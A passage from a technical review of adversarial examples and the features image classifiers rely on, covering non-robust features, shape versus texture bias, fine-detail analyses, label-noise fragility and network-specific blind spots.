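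Wallace also gave a small example with 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. A second network was trained only on altered points that had fooled the first, labeled with the first network's wrong answers. It classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, and its boundary between the two classes loosely followed the first network's.

Engstrom and colleagues answer that their results hold when the second network has a different design from the first, so it cannot be copying weights. It can acquire the first network's features, which they say is their hypothesis. For example, a half-trained network might connect green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on its mistakes would learn the same connection, which is often right for real frogs. If the first network had relied on features that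 were useless for classifying new photographs, a network that copied them would have failed on those photographs.

They add that training a second network on the first network's wrong answers isn't always enough to make it copy the first. The labels on Nakkiran's non-transferring images also agree with the first network's answers, but the network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. If distillation alone explained the results, the two kinds of altered image should have worked equally well.

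This reply is mostly right. The miniature example shows that one network can recover another's boundary, but its labels were random, so neither network could have predicted the labels of new points. The 2019 networks succeeded on new photographs, so the feature they learned must be useful in the defined sense, however they acquired it.

Wallace's experiments show that a network's success after training on images that look mislabelled is not, by itself, evidence that it learned features people can't see. The photographs were unaltered, so the second network may have learned about cats from a visible clue, such as a pointed ear on a dog. The case for non-robust features has to rest on two conditions together: a small limit on changes to each image, which keeps the visible content in place, and a fixed rule for assigning target classes, which makes that content point to the wrong class.

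Wallace's argument also affects what the 43.7% measures. A first network learned features from 50,000 correctly labelled photographs, and the attack then added those features to every image. The result shows that a second network can learn the features once they have been added, but not how easily a network would learn them from ordinary photographs, although the first network evidently did.

### Proofs that networks can learn from perturbations

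The theory helps to explain how so much information fits into so small a change. Kumano and colleagues gave the first proof that it can. They considered two classes, a network with one hidden layer, and training images that are nearly at right angles to one another when treated as lists of numbers. Earlier work had shown that such a network, after unlimited training, makes the same decisions as a simple sum over the training images:

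$$F(z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle$$

Here $z$ is a new image, $y_n$ is +1 if the training image $x_n$ is a cat and −1 if it is a dog, and the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. The inner product $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ is large when $z$ resembles $x_n$, so the sum rises when $z$ resembles a training cat and falls when it resembles a training dog.

The sum rises fastest in the direction $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$, whatever the image. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ and target $t$ therefore adds

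$$\eta=\varepsilon\,t\;\frac{\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\lVert\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\rVert}$$

To turn the dog into a "cat", then, the attack adds a faint blend of every cat in the training set and subtracts one of every dog, so a single perturbation contains a summary of the whole set.

Now train a second network on the altered images and their new labels $t_n$. Under similar conditions, its decision on a new image $z$ depends on the sign of

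$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\lVert\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\rVert}$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's own weights. The left-hand term comes from the visible photographs and their wrong labels. The right-hand term comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the first network's answer. When the new labels are random, the contributions to the left-hand term mostly cancel. For a test image that slightly resembles all $N$ training images, the right-hand term outgrows the left-hand one in proportion to $\sqrt N$, so with four times as many images its advantage doubles. With enough images, the second network gives the same answers as the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and few others.

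Kumano and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise, which has no visible content that could help or mislead the network. In an artificial task with 10,000 inputs, networks trained on 10,000 noise images with perturbations classified 99% of the original data correctly, compared with 50% for networks trained on pure noise. The effect was much weaker on real datasets. With $\ell_2$ perturbations on noise, accuracy was 27.9% on MNIST, 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, and no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

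Their proof requires the budget to shrink as the training set grows, which doesn't happen in practice. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), from later the same year, removes this restriction and the one about right angles. Its proof covers any distribution of data and an ordinary one-step gradient attack. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder of limited size. But the network has to be extremely wide, and the number of hidden units must grow at least with the square of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million, although about 100 units were enough in the paper's experiments with artificial data.

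Under the newer theorem, the two networks agree on an image if it lies far enough from two approximate class boundaries and on the same side of both. The theorem does not establish how many real photographs meet these conditions.

More importantly for the question of non-robust features, the 2024 papers prove that perturbations contain information about the classes, but the earlier one explicitly does not consider whether this information is robust. A faint blend of all the cat images minus all the dog images could well include a blurred pair of ears, which is the kind of leakage that Goh found. The earlier paper's main result also assumes random targets. For two classes that swap labels, the equivalent of the fixed-target dataset, the researchers had to assume that standard networks concentrate on non-robust features. The theory therefore explains the random-target experiment, which was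 already open to Goh's objection, better than it explains the stronger fixed-target experiment.

### Sufficient features and the features a network relies on

Ilyas and colleagues infer from the fixed-target result that ordinary networks use non-robust features even when robust ones are available. It is hard to doubt that they do so to some extent, because adversarial examples made for one network also fool others, and networks trained on such examples learn to classify real images. It remains unclear how much ordinary networks use these features, because the accuracies measure how well a network can do when it has to rely on a given set of features.

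A network trained on the robust dataset, which contains mainly robust features, reached 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Non-robust features were enough for 43.7%, even though the visible content worked against them. Both kinds of feature can therefore support a good deal of accuracy. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, the ears and the faint patterns both indicate "dog", so a correct answer doesn't show how much each contributed.

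Attacks don't show how much a network relies on non-robust features in unaltered photographs either. The standard network's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 4.5% under an attack budget of 0.25, so non-robust features can outweigh everything else when an attacker changes them as much as the budget allows. In an unaltered photograph, the same features might add only a little to a score that comes mostly from the ears and snout.

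Comparing how often the network predicts the true and shifted labels comes closest to measuring its reliance on non-robust features, because the two kinds of feature disagree there. But PGD had spent 100 steps strengthening the non-robust signal in every training image, probably well beyond its natural level, and in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ version the predictions still followed the visible content more often. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* proves that standard training learns mainly the non-robust feature, but only for artificial data in which the non-robust patterns are more widespread. Whether photographs of cats and dogs are like that has to be tested. A network can recognise many of them by features that a tiny change would reverse, but these experiments don't measure what share of its ordinary decisions depends on those features.

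## What do the patterns that networks use look like?

The fixed-target experiment shows that a network can learn from patterns people don't notice, but it doesn't show what those patterns are. Researchers who have looked for them write about non-robust features, texture, high-frequency detail and shortcuts. These are different properties, though researchers sometimes treat them as the same, and a test for one is weak evidence about the others.

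A feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by changing the image within a given limit. Texture is a surface pattern that looks much the same wherever you sample it, such as fur, gravel or a pile of bottles. High-frequency detail is anything that changes over a short distance, whether or not it repeats. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the labels in one collection of images but has no reliable connection with the things the labels name. The snow in the husky and wolf photographs is a shortcut, and it fails when the same animal is photographed on grass.

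| Cue | Texture? | High-frequency? | Shortcut? | Non-robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep wrinkles in an elephant's skin | Yes | Partly | No | Not at a small budget |
| A cat's whiskers | No | Yes | No | Only if they are faint |
| Snow behind an animal | Yes | No | Yes | Not at a small budget |
| Cat photographs being slightly brighter overall than dog photographs | No | No | Yes, if the cause is indoor lighting | Yes |

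An attacker can easily reverse the brightness difference in the last row, even though overall brightness involves no fine detail. The average difference is only 2 or 3 levels, and an attacker who may change every colour value by 8 levels can darken each cat photograph by 8.

Shortcuts also fail when circumstances change, whereas non-robust features fail when someone makes a calculated change to the pixels. Papers on adversarial examples often call non-robust features shortcuts, which implies that the network is cheating. But whiskers would still be a good reason to answer "cat" even if they were so faint that an attack could hide them from the network.

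### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) provide the best-known evidence on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture usually indicate different classes. The most famous shows a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 classified the original cat photograph as "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and a picture of bare elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It classified the combined image as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

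People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The networks' answers were mapped to the same 16. The usual score, called shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
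| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues built the test only from objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each one on its own. They also tested silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on these. That result is harder to interpret, because a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings for reasons unrelated to shape.

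The preference depends on the training images. The group repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. The new network also did well on ordinary photographs, with the correct label among its five highest scores 82.6% of the time (its top-5 accuracy). The ordinary network's top-5 accuracy on the repainted images was only 16.4%. Texture is apparently enough to classify most of ImageNet, so standard training does little to make a network learn anything more demanding.

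People can see the elephant skin on the cat, but they give it less weight than networks do. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that networks classify by the same cues as people, but it is not evidence about the patterns that adversarial attacks exploit, which are too faint for people to see.

### Classifying from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images without seeing the whole object. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that each unit's receptive field is at most a small square of the image. It computes a score for every class from each square separately and then averages the scores over the image, so rearranging the squares would not change its answer.

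Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6% with squares 33 pixels wide and 80.5% with squares 17 pixels wide. The lower figure is about the same as AlexNet's. Each smaller square covers about 0.6% of an image 224 pixels wide.

Because the total is a plain average, the researchers could look up which squares had contributed most. Some showed parts that people would name, such as beaks for flamingos and eyes and legs for animals in general. The network also used shortcuts. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. It identified grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by their lettering, which led it to mistake printed T-shirts for books.

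A BagNet therefore only partly fits the popular picture, because it can detect a beak but doesn't combine parts into a whole bird. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a network, five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle.

BagNets show that local patterns are enough to classify ImageNet images well, but ordinary networks might also use the way those patterns are arranged. To test this, the researchers scrambled photographs in a way that kept the local patterns but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. The researchers also covered patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of covering separate patches simply add up. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels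 apart, but deeper and more accurate networks were less like BagNets because they combined distant parts of the image more. Olah and colleagues also found that InceptionV1 uses some spatial layout, since its dog-head circuit requires the head to be on the correct side of the neck.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conclusion drawn from the elephant-skinned cat. They object that the "texture" often includes pieces of shape, such as recognisable parts of chairs, and that it fills the background as well as the object, so there is more of it. They add that people answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

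Their more basic objection is that a network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet not depend on texture to classify ordinary photographs well. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test.

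| Share of original accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
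| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, and the finer shuffle reduced it by nearly three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions included zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall.

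But the treatments were not equally strong. By the group's measurements, the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of an image's edge structure, while the smoothing filter left 52% of its texture. Part of the larger loss from shuffling may therefore reflect the stronger treatment. Shuffling also creates straight seams that don't appear in natural photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them and can add artefacts. They also note that some modern training recipes already include similar disruptions, which would make networks trained that way look better than they should.

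The two sides also disagree partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a texture can contain small shapes, such as a "bottle texture" made of many bottles side by side. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would fit inside a BagNet's 33-pixel square. They would count a flamingo's beak as local shape, while the other side would call it a local feature, but a person can see and name it either way.

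*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found further problems with the 2018 images. When convolutional networks could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of 16 categories, their first answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so for most images it matched neither. People agreed well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. The shape-bias score can also mislead, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

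Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images, each showing either a shape or a texture in as pure a form as they could. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. A texture preference of 0.5 means a network scores equally well on both kinds of image. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, against 0.77 on the 2018 images. These results don't quite contradict each other, because the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, while the old one measures which cue it follows when the two conflict. Even on the new images, convolutional networks on average got more textures right (63%) than shapes (46%).

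The 2018 finding still accurately describes how older networks classify images that combine one animal's shape with another's skin texture. But the broader claim that these networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture and largely ignore shape has lost much of its support.

### Newer networks

Training seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and transformers. In the table above, modern training closed most of the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformers with no change to its design, and CLIP came closest to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very large transformer matched human shape and texture preferences better than any earlier model.

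Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, fall between the old networks and people in how often they go by shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of them, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on the 2018 images. When the models had to pick from a list of classes, they chose the shape 52.9% to 73.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for CLIP, which supplies the visual part of many of these models. Rewording the question moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%.

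Gavrikov and colleagues also found that, in the few models whose confidence they could inspect, nearly all of it was on one cue. In one of these models, the shape and texture answers were the top two in only 17.7% of cases. The visual part had still passed information about both cues to the language part, which discarded one. Finding a clear "cat shape" signal inside such a model therefore would not show that its answer depended on that signal.

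Recent evidence suggests that learning from language makes networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on a small set of images in which shape and texture conflicted. Networks with standard training mostly followed texture, while those that also learned from language relied on shape much more.

Networks can also learn to rely more on shape without language. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, following measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. On one large image collection, this raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Contrast mattered more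 than blur. In a separate comparison, developing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, while developing sharpness alone gave 0.41.

A network with a high shape bias may still not see whole objects. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 tiles that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both. Guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

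An ordinary vision transformer scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on images with captions, scored 77.78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, scored 61.11%, and BagNets stayed near chance, as expected. Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference to these scores. Doshi and colleagues point out that shape bias rises whenever a network gets worse at texture, even if it gets no better at shape.

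Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with pictures in which the elements of a scene are arranged to form a hidden shape. Even with instructions to look for the shape, ChatGPT-4o identified it in only 15.17% of the pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.24% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.47%. The researchers' own network, which is much smaller, identified it in 36.21%. The three vision-language models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what late-2026 models can do.

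### Fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. Widely spaced waves, or low frequencies, make up the broad areas of a picture, and closely spaced ones make up its edges and fine detail. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses this to split an image $x$ into two parts:

$$x = x_l + x_h,\qquad x_l=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_r\odot\mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

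The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts the image into a table of wave strengths, the mask $M_r$ keeps only those with frequency at most $r$, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into a picture. The rest of the image is the fine detail, $x_h$. The paper argues that convolutional networks exploit $x_h$, and that this is one reason their success on new images can puzzle people.

Fine detail and non-robust features partly overlap. In most photographs the fine waves are weak, so a small attack can cancel or replace them. But a black whisker against white fur is fine detail that survives a small attack, and the difference in overall brightness from the first table is a non-robust feature with no fine detail. In Goh's linear examples, the finer patterns were less robust and also less useful, which is another reason for caution.

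Newer models vary in how much they use fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues blended the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another and asked two vision-language models what they saw. Among answers that matched either photograph, LLaVA-NeXT 7B followed the coarse part 52.4% of the time and InternVL-Chat 1.1 followed it 34.5% of the time. *VFA* (2024) measured the range of frequencies that models use to recognise objects. In people this range is about one octave, a doubling of frequency. Models use a wider range, but it narrows as they get larger, and extrapolating the trend suggests that a model with about 31 billion parameters would match people. Size is not the only influence, since further training on the ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet widened the range again.

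### Images on which two networks disagree

Even if non-robust features help a network on average, they should sometimes mislead it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for unattacked photographs where this happens. They ran two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, on the 50,000 ImageNet images set aside for testing.

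| | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks right | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Only the standard network right | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the robust network right | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Both wrong | 9,787 | 19.57% |

The standard network is more accurate overall, but it misclassifies more than 2,000 photographs (4.28%) that the robust network gets right. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", non-robust patterns that happen to point to the wrong class. The group was about the same size for other convolutional networks and slightly smaller for vision transformers.

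They then removed fine detail from the photographs and ran the standard network again. With a strong filter ($r=30$), its accuracy on the images that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%. With a milder filter ($r=50$), its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the images that only the robust network had classified correctly, and fell only to 85.1% on the images that both networks had classified correctly.

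In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarse part of one that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail were misleading on its own, the standard network should repeat its mistake on the new picture. It did so in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When they reassembled a misclassified photograph from its own two parts, the mistake persisted 99.9% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the right coarse structure, and call this dependence "spectral-spatial locking".

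Filtering moves accuracy on the two groups of images in opposite directions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the way the groups were selected guarantees those directions. Accuracy starts at 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so it can only fall on the first and rise on the second.

Suppose a network classifies 60% of some borderline photographs correctly, and any slight disturbance makes it classify them afresh, with the same 60% chance of being right. Disturbing only the photographs it got right would lower its accuracy on them from 100% to 60%, while disturbing only the ones it got wrong would raise it from 0% to 60%. Photographs near the boundary between two classes can produce these changes without any special pattern, and photographs on which two networks disagree are likely to be near such a boundary.

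Several of the paper's other results fit this explanation. Accuracy on the 2,140 images also recovered when the researchers zoomed in, and even when they painted over a border of 2%. Cropping 2% of the image moved 738 photographs out of the group and 873 new ones in, so its membership changed a great deal with little change in size. One would also expect this if borderline cases were being decided afresh, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a paradox about where misleading patterns go. The group contained mostly different photographs for different network designs. The standard network's average confidence in its wrong answers on the group was only 0.52.

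The cleanest control would replace the robust network with a second standard one, trained from a different random start. If filtering had a similar effect on photographs on which two standard networks disagree, the effect would have little to do with non-robust features. Filtering the photographs that both networks got wrong would also help, though less, because those are probably harder. Zhang and colleagues report neither control. They used 17 different robust networks, but every comparison was between a standard network and a robust one.

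Some of the filtering effect may well be genuine. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on weak patterns, many of which are fine detail, so disagreement with a robust network should pick out photographs where fine detail mattered. Without the control, nobody can tell how much of the 76-point fall or the 32-point rise is due to this selection.

The pasting experiment also has a simpler explanation. A detail with a small effect can tip a borderline photograph into the wrong class but be far too weak to do the same to one that both networks classify correctly. To establish that alignment matters, the group would need to show that the same detail changes the classification of equally borderline photographs only when it lines up.

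The filter also doesn't separate whiskers from speckle. At $r=30$, the finest waves it leaves in a picture 224 pixels wide are about 7.5 pixels from crest to crest, so most whiskers would disappear along with any faint speckle. When a standard network can no longer recognise a cat in the filtered picture, it may have been relying on the whiskers or on a pattern nobody could name.

### Pieces of larger patterns

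In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. These pieces predict the label because the whole animal is present, and a small change to the image can erase them because they are small. Alternatively, non-robust features might respond to accidental patterns in the image collection that have nothing to do with the visible animal.

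To distinguish the two, they trained networks to rely mainly on non-robust features, using their own versions of the random-target and fixed-target datasets. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt in the same way as Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset. If non-robust features respond to unrelated accidents, the rebuilt images should lack them, and the networks should do no better than chance. If the features respond to pieces of larger patterns, rebuilding those patterns should restore some of the pieces, and the networks should do better than chance.

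On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images correctly, against 10% for guessing, but Goh's objection about leakage applies here too. With fixed targets, accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 14.3%. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reasonably treats these last figures as lower bounds, since whatever the network learned from the visible content should have pulled its accuracy below 10%.

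The fixed-target results on nine broad ImageNet classes were higher, at 21.8% to 24.4%. The paper compares them with 11.1%, which is the accuracy expected from guessing only if the classes are equal in size. The classes were unequal in Ilyas and colleagues' version, so this comparison is less reliable than the one on CIFAR-10.

Entanglement would explain why adversarial changes look like static even when they exploit something meaningful. An attack would make thousands of tiny adjustments to fragments of fur, nose and whisker all over the image, each too small to look like anything. But the experiment shows only that some non-robust features occur together with robust ones. It doesn't identify the pieces. The researchers offer whiskers and the dog's nose as illustrations of what such a piece might be, but they did not test whether any network had learned either.

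## Do non-robust features belong to the world, the dataset or the single network?

Suppose some faint pattern makes a network answer "cat". The pattern may occur wherever there are cats, because it comes from something cats have, such as the fine grain of their fur. It may occur only in one collection of photographs, perhaps because people photograph cats indoors, where cameras add a particular kind of noise. Perhaps any network could use the pattern, but only those trained in a certain way do. Or the photographs may contain no such pattern, and the network's score for "cat" rises steeply when an image is changed in a particular direction, for reasons unrelated to cats.

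We can't tell what a network has learned about cats without knowing which of these is true. The table shows the results we would expect from four tests.

| What the attack exploits | Fools a second network trained the same way? | Fools a network trained by another method? | Helps to classify new photographs from the same source? | Helps with photographs from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern that holds wherever cats appear | Usually | Often | Yes | Yes |
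| A pattern that holds only in the dataset | Usually | Often | Yes | No |
| A pattern that only one training method exploits | Usually | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A blind spot of one network | No | No | No | No |

The rows can overlap because where a pattern holds is separate from which networks pick it up. Even if only networks trained with one method use a pattern, it must hold at least in the dataset, or it would not help them with new photographs.

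The 2019 debate mostly used the words "bugs", for flaws in a network, and "features", for useful patterns in the data. The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues argued that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still learn useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is their only cause.

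### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran showed that bugs are easy to find if you look for them. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane probably makes the picture a little bluer, because photographs of aeroplanes usually include sky. Blue really is a clue to "aeroplane", so the change will sway other networks too. To leave such clues out, each step of his non-transferring attack also lowers the error of ten other networks on the correct class:

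$$x \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x-\alpha\Big[\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, the $f_i$ are the ten others, $t$ is the target class, $y$ is the correct class, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips the change to the budget. Making the picture bluer lowers the error of $f$ on "aeroplane" but raises the error of the others on "dog", so the two effects tend to cancel, leaving mostly changes that affect $f$ alone.

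With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 levels out of 255, this attack fooled the network it targeted 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But another ResNet-18, which had played no part in the attack, gave the class the attacker chose for only 0.8% of the images, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then made a fixed-target dataset with each attack. A network trained on the ordinary version classified 23.7% of real test images correctly, while one trained on the non-transferring version classified only 2.5% correctly.

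The 2.5% is below the 10% expected from guessing because the network relied on the visible dog, and it gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. The attack may have encouraged this, because the second half of the formula strengthens anything the ten other networks associate with "dog", including faint patterns. Some patterns for the target class might therefore have been present but outweighed.

Choosing the targets at random avoids this problem. The label then has no connection with the original class, so neither the visible dog nor a strengthened dog pattern can mislead the new network. When Crawford and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, training on ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy on real photographs, while training on non-transferring ones gave 11.3%, barely better than guessing. The 11.3% result is less ambiguous evidence than the earlier 2.5% that non-transferring attacks carry almost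 no usable information about the target class.

Blind spots therefore exist close to nearly every image. But Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to steer the attack towards them. Without this steering, PGD finds patterns that other networks share.

### Black and white squares

In another experiment, Nakkiran made a network fragile using data that seem to contain nothing fragile. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every value is +1) or all black (every value is −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction added to each value. Any single value is enough to tell white from black, even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9. However, 10% of the labels are wrong.

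He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it gave the listed label for 99.9% of them, including mislabeled ones. An attacker could then reverse its answer on almost every test image by changing each pixel value by 0.01. When he instead stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The network is vulnerable because it memorises the wrong labels. Any two white squares differ only in their speckle, by at most 0.2 in each value. If the network has memorised a white training square labelled "black", every other white square is within 0.2 of an image that the network classifies as black. An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 only has to copy that image's speckle. Any network that fits all the training labels has this weakness, whatever its design.

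Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version. Let $\eta$ be the share of training labels that are wrong at random, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ needed to cover all possible images. (A ball is the set of images within a given distance of its centre.) Take any classifier that fits all $m$ training labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can make it err on at least a quarter of all images, provided that

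$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

The proof resembles the argument about speckle. With enough training images, every well-populated ball contains a mislabelled image, and everything else in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of it. For the squares, with a budget of 0.2, one ball covers all the white images and another covers all the black ones, so $N$ is 2. About 960 training images are enough for 99% certainty, and the experiment used 10,000.

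At a budget of 0.01, however, $N$ has about 4,000 digits, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Paleka and Sanyal point out the same difficulty with real data. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the theorem would need more than $10^{784}$ images to explain an effect that appears with 50,000. They also proved that the guarantee can't be made much better without further assumptions, because for some kinds of data a classifier can memorise a huge number of wrong labels and stay robust. So the drop from 0.2 to 0.01 must come from how a ResNet-18 fits a wrong label. Presumably it bends its decision boundary over a wide region instead of making a small exception for one image.

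It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs. Image collections contain wrong labels, and standard training usually continues until the network fits nearly all of them. But Paleka and Sanyal found that human labellers' mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones. The squares show that overfitting alone can make a network fragile, but not that it is the main reason a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

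### How many ordinary attacks use a blind spot?

Crawford and colleagues tried to sort ordinary attacks into the two kinds. They trained four more copies of the network under attack, each from a different random start, and averaged the outputs of these copies. They then measured how far an attack on the original network moved this average:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{D_{y,t}}$$

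Here $\tilde f$ is the average output, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two lists of class probabilities differ. $D_{y,t}$ is the average distance between ordinary photographs of the original class and ordinary photographs of the target class. A value near 1 means that altering the dog changes the other copies' outputs about as much as replacing it with a real cat would. A value near 0 means that the attack affected only the network it was made for.

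The next table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. An attack counts as using a blind spot if the value is below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM trains on the worst small change to the network's weights, whereas adversarial training uses the worst small change to the image.

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Accuracy under attack, standard training | Successful attacks that use a blind spot, standard training | The same share after SAM |
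|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With a budget of 8, the usual one for CIFAR-10, almost every successful attack also shifted the other copies. The patterns behind the standard attacks are therefore not specific to one network.

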